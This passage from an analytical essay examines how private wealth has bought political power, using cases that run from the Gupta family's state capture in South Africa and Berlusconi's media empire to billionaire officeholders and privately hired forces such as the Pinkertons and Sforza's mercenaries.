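After 1913 a man in Clark's position had to win by persuading tens of thousands of voters instead of paying 50 people. Voters marked their ballots in secret, so they could take his money and vote against him.

Schiller and Stewart nevertheless think the reform failed. From three contests, including Clark's, they estimate that candidates in the era of indirect election spent about $215 million a year in 2012 dollars, compared with $1.168 billion for the Senate races of 2012. Two of the three contests were notoriously expensive, so the earlier total was probably even lower, which supports their argument. But they adjust only for prices, not for the enormous growth of the economy. As a share of the economy, the $1 million in Montana would be roughly $1 billion in 2016. Spending is also a poor measure of influence here, because a bribe secures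 a legislator's vote more reliably than an advertisement wins over voters.

Senators' behaviour is a better test. Gailmard and Jenkins (2005), in *Agency, Monitoring, and Electoral Institutions*, compared senators' voting records in presidential election years from 1872 to 2004, using each state's presidential vote as a measure of its voters' views. After direct election, senators from moderate states voted less extremely, and two senators from the same state differed more from each other. Gailmard and Jenkins explain both changes by arguing that state legislators followed politics closely and could hold senators to the legislators' own preferences, while voters paid less attention but pulled senators towards what the state wanted.

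That fits the idea that voters gained power, but the evidence is indirect. Much else changed in American politics over those 130 years, and a senator can vote moderately on most bills and still protect a mining company in his state.

### Did voters win, or did business?

Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that large companies wanted much of the federal regulation of these years because it protected them from smaller competitors and from harsher state laws. The big meatpackers, for instance, backed federal inspection, which helped them sell abroad. Kolko's account contradicts the many historians who have described the regulation as a victory of angry voters over the trusts. The historian Richard Hofstadter doubted that Roosevelt would have been a progressive at all without more radical rivals to fend off.

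Share prices in 1901 are hard to reconcile with Kolko's argument. Shares in the merged firms fell furthest, which they should not have done if big business had expected to benefit from Roosevelt. But the prices reflect only what investors expected at the time, and companies had years to influence the laws that followed. Business was also divided, since a monopoly's customers and competitors had good reasons to want it broken up. Even the Tillman Act may have pleased some executives, because it allowed them to refuse levies like Hanna's.

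Kolko is more convincing on how little the reforms hurt. Neither a top tax rate of 7% nor the break-up of his company threatened Rockefeller. But the income tax and the direct election of senators are hard to explain as things the largest companies wanted, and later voters could use both more forcefully. Voters seem to have won the rule changes, but the rich lost much less money than the size of the fight would suggest.

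None of these men came close to controlling the state. They could not command the army. Steelmakers hired Pinkerton guards against strikers at Homestead in 1892, but the governor's militia had to secure the plant. They also fought one another, as Clark and Daly did, and each could pay to expose the other. They could not hold a president to a bargain either. Standard Oil's executives gave at least $100,000 to Roosevelt's campaign in 1904, and two years later his government filed the suit that broke up the company.

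## The Gupta family and state capture

In South Africa, a judicial inquiry found that one family, the Guptas, had a far stronger hold on a president than any of the American industrialists had, and kept it for most of a decade. South Africans call this "state capture". Three researchers had developed that concept in about 2000 to describe the sale of laws in former Soviet bloc countries, which was a rather different problem.

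### Paying for the rules

*Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) distinguishes three practices that people tended to lump together. A firm captures the state when it makes illicit private payments to officials to shape laws, decrees or regulations. A firm has influence, in the paper's narrow sense, when it shapes the same rules without paying, often because it is large, partly state-owned or has dealt with the officials for years. Administrative corruption means paying officials to bend existing rules.

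A brewer who wants less foreign competition engages in state capture if he pays legislators to ban imported beer. If he gets the ban because the trade minister used to run the brewery, that is influence. If he pays a customs inspector to hold up a rival's lorries, that is administrative corruption. These distinctions don't depend on the size of the bribe or the rank of the person who takes it. The concept of state capture extended George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture from the rules for one industry to lawmaking in general.

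The World Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development tested the idea in 1999 with the Business Environment and Enterprise Performance Survey (BEEPS), which covered managers of nearly 4,000 firms in 22 countries, from Albania to Uzbekistan. Interviewers asked the managers whether their business had been directly and significantly affected by private payments to officials to influence decisions in parliament, the executive, the criminal and civil courts, the central bank and the political parties. The researchers sorted countries into "high-capture" and "low-capture" groups by the share of firms that said yes. They called firms that had made such payments themselves "captors".

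*State Capture in Transition*, by Hellman and Kaufmann, found that captor firms in high-capture countries grew more than twice as fast as other firms and were more than five times as likely to have seen their property rights become more secure. In low-capture countries captors gained little. But firms as a whole grew less than half as fast in high-capture countries as in low-capture ones, and the 2000 paper estimated the loss at about ten percentage points of growth over three years. Firms that paid for ordinary administrative corruption got no particular benefit from it.

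The captors were often new private firms. Large firms left over from communism had inherited connections in government and did not need to buy them, while new firms lacked those connections and had less secure property. New firms with weak property rights were almost twice as likely to be captors as those with better protection. Many were paying for things that a working state provides to everyone, such as courts that enforce contracts.

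These results depend on what managers were willing to tell an interviewer. A manager who had bribed a minister had good reason to deny it, and the most successful captors may have had the most to hide. Managers might also have reported bribery by others because they had read about it in the newspapers. The researchers allowed for differences between countries and types of firm when they compared growth, but it is hard to tell from a single survey whether the bribery or the growth came first, since firms that were already growing quickly could better afford to bribe a legislator. The sample averaged only about 180 firms per country, so it provides little information about the captors in any one country and could easily have missed a single family close to the president.

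### One very important friend

Ajay, Atul and Rajesh Gupta came from northern India. Atul arrived in South Africa in 1993, as apartheid was ending, and the brothers built up a computer business. They became friends with Jacob Zuma before he was elected president in 2009, and his son Duduzane became a director and shareholder in their companies. In 2013, a jet that the Guptas had chartered to bring wedding guests from India landed at the Waterkloof air force base, and many South Africans understood for the first time how close the two families were. eNCA's *Zuma, the Guptas and the making of state capture* (2026) describes the landing as the moment that exposed how deeply the Guptas were involved in politics and business.

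Most of what we know about the rest comes from the State Capture Commission. Judge Raymond Zondo chaired it from 2018, and it published its findings in 2022. Zondo could compel witnesses to testify, but his findings are not criminal verdicts. The Guptas and Zuma deny wrongdoing, as do the executives Brian Molefe, Anoj Singh and Siyabonga Gama, according to Engineering News' *State capture inquiry wants former Transnet execs to be prosecuted for graft*.

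The friendship was valuable because of how South Africa runs its state companies. The president appoints the minister of public enterprises, who has great power over board appointments at companies such as Transnet, which runs the freight railways and ports, and Eskom, which generates most of the country's electricity. The boards help choose the executives, who award contracts worth billions of rand. A family that could sway the president's appointments therefore did not need to bribe a majority of parliament, whereas William Clark had needed the votes of 50 legislators in Montana.

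Zondo listed several officials whom Zuma had removed to serve the Guptas' interests, according to BusinessLIVE's *If Guptas wanted good ministers gone, Jacob Zuma made it happen* (2022). One was Themba Maseko, the head of the government's communication service, who testified that Ajay Gupta had demanded government advertising for the family's newspaper. Zondo found that Zuma replaced Maseko because he would not cooperate.

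Corruption Watch's *Zondo final report* (2022) recounts that Salim Essa, an associate of the family, had far more say over purchasing at Transnet than the executives admitted. Molefe, the chief executive, and Singh, the finance chief, later moved to Eskom, where the minister, Lynne Brown, helped install managers and board members whom the Guptas had chosen. DispatchLIVE (2022) reported Zondo's conclusion that "the Guptas were in control of the Eskom board".

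### The finance ministry in December 2015

The National Treasury was harder to capture. It has to approve many of the government's largest financial commitments, and two finance ministers in a row, Pravin Gordhan and Nhlanhla Nene, had refused to approve deals they thought unlawful or unaffordable.

The deputy finance minister, Mcebisi Jonas, testified that on 23 October 2015, at the Guptas' house in Johannesburg, Rajesh Gupta offered him Nene's job. Jonas said Gupta also offered him R600 million, then about $44 million, if he would work with the family. He refused. The Mail & Guardian reports that Zondo retold this testimony in his chapter on the Treasury. The Guptas deny making the offer.

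On 9 December Zuma dismissed Nene. He said Nene was taking a post at the BRICS countries' new development bank, an explanation Zondo considered nonsensical. The new minister, Des van Rooyen, was a little-known member of parliament. The rand fell to a record low, bankers warned leaders of the ruling African National Congress (ANC) about the damage, and after four days Zuma gave the job back to Gordhan.

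How much did the Guptas have to do with it? Zondo thought Van Rooyen's appointment "must have received the approval of the Guptas", according to Daily Maverick (2022), partly because he was such a strange choice. By itself that is weak evidence, since presidents sometimes pick obscure loyalists for their own reasons. Zuma had other reasons to want Nene gone, too. The State Capture Commission's *Part IV* opens its account of the Treasury with pressure from Zuma himself, his energy minister and the chair of South African Airways. Among the deals that Nene had resisted was a plan to buy nuclear power stations. (The Guptas owned a uranium mine, so they might have profited from that plan as well.)

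Jonas's testimony is stronger evidence. If it is true, the family offered Nene's job to someone else almost seven weeks before it was vacant. Phone records obtained by the Public Protector, the country's anti-corruption ombudsman, also placed Van Rooyen near the Guptas' house several times shortly before his appointment. Zondo seems right to conclude that the family was involved, though Zuma might well have dismissed Nene without their prompting.

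Zuma was due to step down as leader of the ANC in December 2017, and the family seems to have known that its time was limited. Zondo wrote that the Guptas wanted to capture the Treasury before Zuma's presidency ended, according to TimesLIVE's *State capture report* (2022). In March 2017 Zuma dismissed both Gordhan and Jonas, using a fake intelligence report as a pretext.

### Locomotives and a coal mine

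According to Daily Maverick, Zondo cited evidence that Transnet had irregularly awarded contracts worth R41.2 billion (about $2.7 billion at the early 2022 exchange rate) for the benefit of companies linked to the Guptas or Essa. The family's own takings were much smaller, since this figure is the total value of the contracts and Transnet received locomotives and advice for some of the money.

The family itself rarely had to sell anything to Transnet, because it could earn money from other companies' sales. In one common arrangement, a large foreign supplier took on a local partner that did little or none of the work, and part of the payment went on to companies connected with Essa. The biggest purchase was of 1,064 locomotives. Prosecutors allege that executives improperly brought Regiments Capital into a 2012 advisory contract led by the consultancy McKinsey, and so inflated the contract's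 value by more than R305 million (Mabasa, 2026, *Molefe, Singh lose bid to have multibillion-rand Transnet corruption case struck off*). Leaked emails included an agreement in which the Chinese manufacturer promised a company of Essa's in Hong Kong about a fifth of the price of 359 of the locomotives.

Splitting the money this way helped hide it. Transnet's accounts would show a payment to a well-known supplier for a real product, and an auditor would have to follow the money through two or three more companies to find the Guptas.

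The purchase of the Optimum coal mine is an even better example of how the family turned control of a state company into property. The mine belonged to the commodities firm Glencore and sold coal to Eskom. Glencore turned down Ajay Gupta's offer of R1 billion because the mine had R2.5 billion in debt. The minister of mineral resources, Mosebenzi Zwane, then travelled to Switzerland to urge Glencore's chief executive to sell to the Guptas. The Mail & Guardian reports that Glencore agreed to sell the mine to the family's company Tegeta for R2.15 billion on 10 December 2015, the day after Zuma dismissed Nene.

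Tegeta did not have the money to buy the coal company, which was a supplier to Eskom, the publicly owned electricity company. Eskom approved a guarantee of R1.6 billion and paid Tegeta R659 million in advance for coal. The advance covered almost a third of the price. Zondo found that Eskom's executives had misled the board about the purpose of the transaction, and that its only aim was to stop the Guptas' purchase from collapsing for lack of funds, according to Corruption Watch's *Zondo commission final report* (2022). After the sale, Eskom would go on buying coal from the Guptas.

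### How the Guptas lost their hold

Several groups worked against the family, and most of them did not answer to Zuma. In 2016 the country's largest banks closed the Gupta companies' accounts. That year the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, investigated the family's dealings after Jonas spoke publicly about the alleged bribe. She ordered Zuma to set up a judicial inquiry but required the chief justice to choose the judge, because Zuma was one of the people it would investigate. Zuma challenged her order in court, lost in December 2017, and appointed the Zondo Commission the following month.

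From mid-2017, journalists at amaBhungane, Daily Maverick and News24 published stories based on a huge leak of emails from the Guptas' companies. Reporters had previously relied mostly on unnamed witnesses, but the emails gave them contracts, invoices and travel bookings. Some of the emails suggested that public money meant for a dairy project for poor farmers had helped pay for a Gupta family wedding in 2013.

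None of these people could remove the president, but the ANC could. Cyril Ramaphosa won the party leadership in December 2017 by 179 votes out of about 4,700, beating Nkosazana Dlamini-Zuma, Zuma's former wife and preferred successor. The party then forced Zuma out in February 2018. If 90 delegates had switched their votes, the Guptas might have kept a friendly president. The leaks probably helped Ramaphosa, though he also had union and business support, and many delegates voted with their provincial leaders. The party's internal contest ended the arrangement, but the margin was too narrow to show that South Africa's institutions would reliably have stopped it.

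Within days of losing their protector, several Gupta companies, including the one that owned Optimum, sought protection from their creditors. The last bank willing to serve them was also leaving the country. Much of the Guptas' South African business failed within a month, whereas John D. Rockefeller grew richer after the break-up of Standard Oil.

### Few convictions by late 2026

The brothers had gone abroad, mostly to Dubai, and have never stood trial in South Africa. Police in the United Arab Emirates arrested Atul and Rajesh in 2022, but a court there refused to extradite them the following year. They had still not returned to South Africa by the autumn of 2026. allAfrica's *SA's Gupta Extradition Flop Now Dulls UAE's Shiny Approach* (2026) pointed out that the UAE had meanwhile sent other wanted men home, including the alleged cartel boss Daniel Kinahan, who went back to Ireland in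 August.

Prosecutors brought the main locomotive case to court in 2022, and it had not reached trial by the end of November 2026. Molefe, Singh, Gama and their co-accused asked the High Court in Johannesburg to strike the case off the roll, arguing that the four-year delay and disputes over terabytes of electronic evidence had harmed their defence. Mabasa reports that the judge refused on 26 November. He found that the state was not solely to blame for the delay, told prosecutors to give the defence a searchable copy of the evidence, and postponed the case to 18 January 2027.

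Prosecutors have had some success in smaller cases. In October 2026 a court convicted two company directors and several Gupta-linked companies of fraud and money laundering involving R107.5 million (Nemakonde, 2026, *Two directors, Gupta-linked companies convicted of R107.5m fraud, money laundering*). That is about a quarter of one percent of the R41.2 billion in Transnet contracts. The court was due to hear sentencing arguments on 1 December but postponed them to 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Gupta-linked R107m convicts must wait until 2027 for sentencing*).

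The state has had more success recovering money from foreign suppliers, which have assets and reputations to protect. The engineering firm ABB agreed in 2020 to return R1.56 billion to Eskom and in 2022 to pay about R2.5 billion more in South Africa. McKinsey's African business agreed in 2024 to pay over $120 million to settle American and South African bribery cases.

### Access before wealth

The Guptas were in business before they had influence with President Zuma, but most of their fortune seems to have come from the state afterwards. Their wealth therefore fails the test for having caused their power, because much of it came after they gained that power. Zuma's friendship gave them access to appointments. The people appointed gave them contracts, and the contracts paid for further jobs, gifts and offers to officials. The R600 million allegedly offered to Jonas would have been hard to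 fund from the profits of a computer wholesaler.

Each turn of this loop made the next easier but also made the family more dependent on Zuma. They relied on one man with a fixed term, whereas Cosimo de' Medici had spread his favours over a few hundred Florentine families. A narrow party vote was therefore enough to end the Guptas' influence. At their height they had captured Transnet and Eskom, which is the third of the four degrees of power. They did not control the state, because they never held the Treasury for more than a few days before 2017 and could not stop the courts, the banks or the Public Protector from acting against them.

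The Guptas' experience suggests that someone who already has a friend in office can gain a lot with modest spending. A founder with a large AI fortune would instead start with plenty of money and perhaps no such friend, and the Guptas' case offers little evidence about how easily money alone can buy one.

### Has the term become too loose?

In the 2000 paper, state capture meant firms paying officials for favourable rules. Dávid-Barrett defines it more broadly as narrow interest groups taking control of the institutions and processes that make public policy. Ismail (2025) writes that people now generally understand it as high-level corruption involving close collusion between the executive and a small business elite. The Rift Valley Institute (2026) mentions Zuma's South Africa alongside debates about oligarchs and weakened oversight in the United States.

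Hellman and Kaufmann stretched the term themselves. They came to argue that capture can be legal, because a powerful elite can ensure that the law permits its lobbying and campaign donations. When Kaufmann included these "quasi-legal" forms in his analysis of a 2004 survey of firms in 104 countries, he found that many rich countries had little ordinary bribery but a good deal of capture. Their point about power is reasonable, because a definition limited to crimes would exclude anyone who changed the law first. But the broader definition largely removes the 2000 paper's distinction between capture, which requires a payment, and influence, which does not. A critic can fairly complain that a term covering both a bribed legislator and a legal campaign donation no longer helps anyone decide what to fix.

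The Gupta case fits the original definition of state capture badly. The family mostly wanted contracts and appointments, and its allies got these by breaking South Africa's purchasing rules, which they left largely unchanged. By the 2000 paper's terms, much of this was administrative corruption on an enormous scale. Because the Guptas had not rewritten the law, Madonsela and the judges still had good laws to use against them.

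## Business owners who became heads of government

The Guptas lost their power in South Africa when the ANC removed Jacob Zuma, because all of it had come through him. Some rich business owners avoid depending on a politician by taking office themselves. Silvio Berlusconi, who owned most of Italy's private television, was prime minister three times between 1994 and 2011. Thaksin Shinawatra in Thailand, Andrej Babiš in the Czech Republic and Bidzina Ivanishvili in Georgia were also business owners who became prime minister. All four still depended on other people, but more on voters, coalition partners, judges and generals than on a patron.

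### How often billionaires take office

Krcmaric, Nelson and Roberts, in *Billionaire Politicians*, found that 242 of 2,072 people on the Forbes list of billionaires, or 11.7%, had sought or held office. They counted only formal positions, such as ministries, seats in legislatures and ambassadorships, and left out 37 people who had served in government before they got rich.

Nearly half of the 242 billionaires were Chinese, and most of these sat in national assemblies that approve what the Communist Party has decided. Without China, the rate falls to about 7%. The rate was 29% in autocracies, 5% in democracies, and 3.7% in the United States. Krcmaric and colleagues suggest that billionaires in autocracies may need office to protect their fortunes, while those in democracies can usually get what they want through donations and lobbying without running for office.

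Billionaires won 158 of the 198 direct elections they entered, or 80%. They can wait for a race they expect to win, and a popular incumbent who keeps getting re-elected adds several victories to the count, so 80% isn't the chance a billionaire would have in a race picked at random. Many less wealthy Americans who pay for their own campaigns lose. Only eight of the 2,072 billionaires had held their country's top executive post, including Berlusconi, Thaksin, Babiš and Ivanishvili.

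### Three channels and an emergency decree

Berlusconi made his first fortune building housing around Milan, then moved into television. Italy had banned private broadcasting until 1976 and afterwards allowed it only locally. Berlusconi and his competitors got around this limit by having many local stations show the same programmes at the same time, which gave viewers something very close to a national channel. The Constitutional Court ruled against the practice in 1981, but by 1984 Berlusconi had bought out two competitors and owned three such networks.

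In October 1984 prosecutors in Turin and Rome demanded that Silvio Berlusconi's television transmitters be disconnected. Prime Minister Bettino Craxi, a Socialist, had long been Berlusconi's political sponsor. His government lifted the restrictions by emergency decree, and parliament later made the decree law. Berlusconi's company, now called Mediaset, could reach about half of Italians with a good signal in 1985 and 98% by the end of 1990. A 1990 law made it hard for anyone else to get a licence. Together, Mediaset and the public broadcaster, RAI, had nearly the whole national audience.

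Berlusconi was rich long before he held office, but much of his fortune was economic rent that politicians had protected. He stood to lose it if less friendly politicians came to power.

### A party in three months

That became likely in 1992 and 1993, when corruption investigations destroyed the parties that had governed Italy for over a decade. These parties had won about half the vote in 1992, and their supporters were left without a party. The heirs of the Communist Party, who wanted to reform the television industry, looked set to win the election of March 1994.

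Berlusconi announced a new party, Forza Italia, in December 1993. He could build it quickly because he already had a national organisation in Publitalia, the company that sold advertising for his television channels. Its managers knew business owners all over the country and were used to recruiting and training salespeople. They helped choose candidates and set up local clubs. He also allied with the Northern League in the north and the post-fascist National Alliance in the south, two parties that strongly disliked each other. Forza Italia won 21% of the vote, more than any other party, and Berlusconi became prime minister.

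Another equally rich Italian would have found most of this difficult to copy. He could have bought advertisements, but he would not have had the channels, the sales force or the fame, and he could not have made the governing parties collapse.

### Did his channels win him votes?

Mediaset showed no news until 1991, so in the 1980s its viewers mostly watched soap operas, cartoons, quiz shows and sport. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2017) tested whether even this entertainment affected how people later voted.

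They could do so because the channels arrived in different places at different times. Durante and colleagues obtained the location and power of all 1,710 transmitters that Mediaset operated in 1985 and calculated the signal strength in each of Italy's roughly 8,100 municipalities. Towns near a big transmitter might differ from remote ones in many other ways, so they also calculated the signal each town would have received if Italy were flat. They then compared towns within the same small area. The remaining differences in signal came mostly from the hills between the transmitters and the towns, which should have had little to do with politics.

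A television signal stronger by one standard deviation (a measure of variation) in 1985 raised Forza Italia's share of the 1994 vote by 0.85 percentage points. The effect lasted through the next four elections and was about one point in 2008. It disappeared in 2013, when the same towns gave more votes to the Five Star Movement, a new party led by a former comedian. Towns with a strong signal had voted like their neighbours before 1994, which makes it more likely that television caused the difference.

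The effect was much larger than average among people who watched a lot of television. Early exposure raised the likelihood of voting for Berlusconi by nearly ten percentage points among people who were under 10 or at least 55 when the channels arrived. Those exposed as children did worse on reading and arithmetic tests as adults and were less interested in politics. The older group became attached to the channels, and many later watched Mediaset's news, which favoured Berlusconi. *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV* (Angelucci and De Sio, 2023) argues that the channels changed viewers' values more than their politics.

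The one-point effect reflects only about three more years of Mediaset in the early towns than in the late ones. Durante and colleagues estimate that without Mediaset's entertainment programmes, Berlusconi's coalition would have won 18 fewer district seats in 1994 and 40 fewer in 2001. The coalition won more than 360 of the 630 lower-house seats in both years, so it would probably still have had a majority there. However, these estimates exclude the effects of biased news and of Berlusconi's fame as the channels' owner.

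### Laws for a business and a defendant

Berlusconi's majority passed several laws that helped his company or his defence in court. In 2002 it weakened the law against false accounting, which led courts to drop charges against him. A 2003 law gave immunity from trial to holders of the five highest offices of state, including the prime minister, and suspended one of Berlusconi's bribery trials. A 2005 law shortened the time prosecutors had to complete many cases.

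The most important law for Mediaset was about how many channels one company could own. The Constitutional Court had ruled that one of Mediaset's three channels had to stop ordinary broadcasting by the end of 2003. Berlusconi's government kept the channel on air with a decree, then changed the ownership limit to apply to a company's share of a much larger market that included newspapers, books and cinema. Italy's president refused to sign the first version of the law, but parliament passed a revised one in 2004.

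Taking office also gave Berlusconi some power over RAI, the state broadcaster and the main competitor of his company Mediaset, because the governing majority had a large say in who sat on RAI's board. In 2002 he publicly attacked three RAI presenters, and all three lost their programmes. RAI and Mediaset each had about 39% of the television audience in 2009.

Berlusconi was far from controlling the state. The Constitutional Court struck down the immunity law in 2004, and when his government passed a similar one in 2008, the court struck that down too. His first government had lasted only until December 1994, when the Northern League left it. Voters narrowly rejected him in 1996 and 2006. He resigned for the last time in November 2011, during a debt crisis, after losing his majority. In 2013 Italy's highest criminal court upheld his conviction for tax fraud over Mediaset's purchases of film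 rights, and the Senate expelled him.

### Buying advertisements from the prime minister

A company that wants a favour from a prime minister who owns a television network can buy advertisements from him. Handing him cash would be a serious risk, but buying advertisements is legal and nobody has to declare it as a donation. The money also goes to him rather than to his party.

*Market-Based Lobbying* (DellaVigna, Durante and colleagues, 2016) tests whether companies shifted advertising to Berlusconi's Mediaset while he governed, using quarterly figures for 22 industries from 1993 to 2009. Berlusconi came to power three times in those years, and the study compares the periods when he was in and out of office. Mediaset's share of television advertising, measured against RAI, was 1.5 percentage points higher while he governed, after adjusting for audience size and long-term trends. There was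 no visible effect during his first government, which lasted only a few months.

DellaVigna and colleagues also compared industries, because something else might have changed at the same moments. They asked Italian economists to rate how much each industry could gain from government policy. Only ten replied, but they mostly agreed, placing telecoms, pharmaceuticals and finance near the top and food and clothing near the bottom. The industries with most to gain moved more of their advertising to Mediaset when Berlusconi was in power and bought more of its peak-hour slots, which a general rise in Mediaset's popularity would not explain.

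DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that this brought Mediaset over €1 billion in extra profit across nine years of Berlusconi governments, and that the regulated firms expected favours worth about €2 billion. The second estimate is based on what the firms were willing to pay, so it doesn't measure what they received. Nobody traced a particular advertisement to a particular favour. Some firms may have paid because they feared punishment, but either way they were paying Berlusconi's company because he was prime minister.

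### Firms whose directors narrowly won

Berlusconi is one man, and his company might have prospered anyway. The political scientist David Szakonyi had a much larger sample. For *Businesspeople in Elected Office* (2017), he compared 2,703 Russian firms whose directors ran for regional legislatures between 2004 and 2013. Firms with directors in politics are probably larger and better connected than others, so he focused on close elections. A director who wins by a few votes is likely to resemble one who loses by a few, and so are their firms. If the winners' firms then do better, the seat is probably the reason. (The study of Florence used the luck of the draw for office in much the same way.)

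Winning a seat raised the revenue of a director's firm by 60% and its profitability by 15% over the term. The firms seem to have gained from better access to bureaucrats, since Szakonyi found no sign that banks and investors trusted them more. The gains were much smaller where many other businesspeople had won seats and were competing for the same favours.

Szakonyi's earlier dissertation, *Renting Elected Office* (2016), describes Aleksandr Shpeter, who ran a construction company in the Siberian city of Tomsk and won a seat in 2007. The 2008 financial crisis ruined many builders, and four large local firms disappeared from the market. Critics suspected Shpeter of using his position to get contracts and state loan guarantees. By 2013 his company had 42% of the city's construction market.

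These results concern power producing wealth, the half of the loop that also enriched the Guptas. They come from seats in regional legislatures in a country with weak courts, so the gains may be smaller elsewhere. But even though these seats carry little formal power, they made a large difference to firms.

### Thaksin and the army

Thaksin made his fortune in telecoms, mainly from a government concession to run a mobile phone service in Thailand. He founded a party called Thai Rak Thai in 1998, after the Asian financial crisis had discredited the existing parties. He recruited sitting members of parliament along with their local followings, and promised cheap health care and village loans. His party won nearly half the seats in 2001 and about three-quarters in 2005. Other business families joined him, and 13 of the 100 richest people in Thailand were part of his administration, according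 to Kalyanpur's *THE PRICE OF POWER*.

Thaksin kept his promises on health care and loans, which won him the lasting loyalty of millions of poorer voters, something few rich politicians have. He was less successful with the army, although he promoted relatives and old classmates to senior posts. In January 2006 his family sold its telecoms company to a Singaporean state investor for about $1.9 billion and paid no tax on the sale. Large protests followed in Bangkok. In September, while Thaksin was in New York, the army seized power.

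After the coup, Thai courts dissolved Thaksin Shinawatra's party and confiscated about $1.4 billion of his family's money. But parties loyal to him kept winning elections, and his sister became prime minister in 2011. His opponents could not beat him at the polls, so they used the army and the courts. The coup limited a billionaire's power, but it removed an elected government to do so.

### Babiš and the subsidies

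Babiš owned Agrofert, a large group of farming, food and chemical companies. He founded his party, ANO, in 2011 and paid for it himself. In 2013 he bought two of the main Czech newspapers. A corruption scandal brought down the government that year, and ANO came second in the autumn election. He became finance minister and then served as prime minister from 2017 to 2021. He narrowly lost the 2021 election and lost the 2023 presidential election by a wider margin. In October 2025 ANO won 80 of the 200 seats in the lower house, and he returned as prime minister that December in a coalition with two smaller parties.

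Agrofert receives public subsidies, but Czech and EU conflict-of-interest rules restrict payments to companies that a minister controls. In February 2026 Babiš put his Agrofert shares into a trust and declared the problem solved. The Czech farm fund resumed payments to the group in late April and paid it 204 million crowns (about €8 million) for May, according to Agris.cz's *iROZHLAS.cz* (2026). The fund used its own budget and expected the EU to reimburse it.

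The European Commission examined the trust and disagreed with him. By early September it had held back €3.18 million, according to Domácí Politika's *Babišův svěřenský fond podle Komise střet zájmů neřeší* (2026). Babiš replied that he neither owned Agrofert nor benefited from it. The Commission then asked the Czech authorities not to give companies linked to him any subsidies he could influence as prime minister. Novinky's *Brusel odmítl Babišův trust. Agrofert může přijít o půlmiliardu ročně* put Agrofert's possible loss at half a billion crowns a year. Novinky's *Babišův trust nestačí ani u zemědělských dotací, potvrdila Komise Novinkám* reported that the Commission confirmed in October that the trust was not enough for farm subsidies either, and that the Czech fund would not say what it had done about this.

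Half a billion crowns is well under 1% of Agrofert's annual sales, so the loss would hardly hurt Babiš's fortune. The dispute matters mainly because, although he can influence who runs a Czech ministry, he cannot replace the Commission officials who decide whether to reimburse it.

### Ivanishvili without an office

Ivanishvili made his money in Russian banking and metals in the 1990s before returning to Georgia, a country of fewer than four million people. In 2012 Forbes estimated his fortune at $6.4 billion, about two-fifths of Georgia's GDP that year. A fortune equal to the same share of US GDP would be roughly $12 trillion, more than a dozen times Elon Musk's.

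Ivanishvili used his money to unite a divided opposition under the name Georgian Dream. The governing party was already unpopular, and two weeks before the October 2012 election, television channels showed videos of guards abusing prisoners. Georgian Dream won, and Ivanishvili became prime minister. He resigned after 13 months and named Irakli Garibashvili as his successor. Garibashvili had spent most of his career working for Ivanishvili's businesses. Ivanishvili's former bodyguard later ran the interior ministry, which commands the police.

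Ivanishvili has mostly stayed in the background, except when he was party chairman from 2018 to 2021. But Georgian Dream won every parliamentary election from 2012 to 2024, and he is still thought to be in charge despite several changes of prime minister. The evidence for his power is mostly indirect, because outsiders can see that his former employees hold top posts but not what he tells them. If he chooses the prime minister and the head of the police, he is closer to controlling the state than Berlusconi ever was.

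The main resistance has come from street protests and from abroad. The opposition rejected the result of the 2024 election, large protests began when the government suspended talks on joining the EU, and the United States imposed sanctions on Ivanishvili that December. Voters could still remove his party from power if the elections were fair. But because he is not a minister, parliament cannot dismiss him and the rules on ministers' business interests do not apply to him.

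## Privately funded armed force, from the Pinkertons to Wagner

Thaksin Shinawatra won elections easily, but an army he did not command removed him from office. A rich person might try to avoid this by paying for his own armed men. Hiring enough of them to guard a mine or a factory costs little, but a force that can stand up to a state's army is much harder to buy. Most people who had such a force operated where the state was weak or far away, or got their weapons from the state.

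### Three hundred men on two barges

In the summer of 1892 Henry Clay Frick, who ran Andrew Carnegie's steel company, announced that he would no longer deal with the union at the Homestead works near Pittsburgh. He expected trouble only from the minority of workers who belonged to it, but all 3,800 voted to strike, according to American Heritage. The strikers soon controlled the town and the approaches to the mill, and the county sheriff had too few deputies to move them. To bring in replacement workers, Frick hired 300 men from the Pinkerton National Detective Agency at five dollars a day each.

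The Pinkertons came up the river on two barges before dawn on 6 July. Thousands of strikers and townspeople were waiting on the bank. The two sides shot at each other for much of the day, and about ten people died. Many of the agents were new recruits who had not known where they were going, and some refused to fight. The agents surrendered in the afternoon, and the crowd beat them as they walked through the town.

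Six days later, roughly 8,500 state militiamen arrived on the governor's orders. Under their protection the company reopened the mill with replacement workers, and the strike collapsed in November. The union did not recover at Homestead for more than forty years. The company benefited greatly from this taxpayer-funded force, which was 28 times larger than the private one that had gained it nothing. The governor wanted order restored and the law treated the mill as Carnegie's property, so he had reason to send the militia even without a bribe.

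Congress reacted within weeks, passing the Anti-Pinkerton Act on 5 August 1892 and making it permanent on 3 March 1893 (GAO, 1980). The Act forbids the federal government to employ anyone who works for the Pinkerton agency or a "similar organization". It did not stop a steel company from hiring them. Many states passed their own laws against bringing in armed guards from elsewhere, but mining companies went on using private gunmen against strikers well into the 1920s.

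Later rulings narrowed the federal Act further. In 1977 an appeals court held that an organisation was "similar" only if it offered mercenary, quasi-military forces for hire. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which rules on disputes over federal contracts, adopted that reading and added that armed guards alone do not make a company quasi-military. Applying this reading in *Brian X. Scott* (2006), GAO rejected a would-be contractor's objection to the US Army hiring private companies to guard convoys and a large base in Iraq. It reasoned that the guards could defend themselves but could not take part in offensive operations and had to call for military help if attacked.

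### The captain who took his employer's city

A hired force can lose to its opponents, as the Pinkertons did, but its commander can also defeat the employer, as Francesco Sforza defeated Milan. Italian states in the fifteenth century usually hired an army through a contract with a captain, who recruited the soldiers and handed out their pay. The soldiers therefore depended more on him than on the city that supplied the money.

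Sforza had fought both for and against the Duke of Milan and had married the duke's only child, Bianca Maria. When the duke died in 1447 without a legitimate heir, the Milanese declared a republic and hired Sforza to defend it against Venice. While working for them, he became lord of Pavia, a city they considered theirs. He beat the Venetians in September 1448, made a deal with them the next month and turned his army on Milan. After a long blockade, a hungry crowd overthrew the republic's government in February 1450, and the city accepted Sforza as duke.

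Sforza had gained control of the state, and his descendants held Milan until a French army drove them out in 1499. Cosimo de' Medici, who wanted a friendly ruler in Milan, provided some of the money, but Milan had paid for much of the army that later starved the city. Sforza's marriage also gave the Milanese a reason to accept him that another captain could not have offered.

### A plot that too many people knew about

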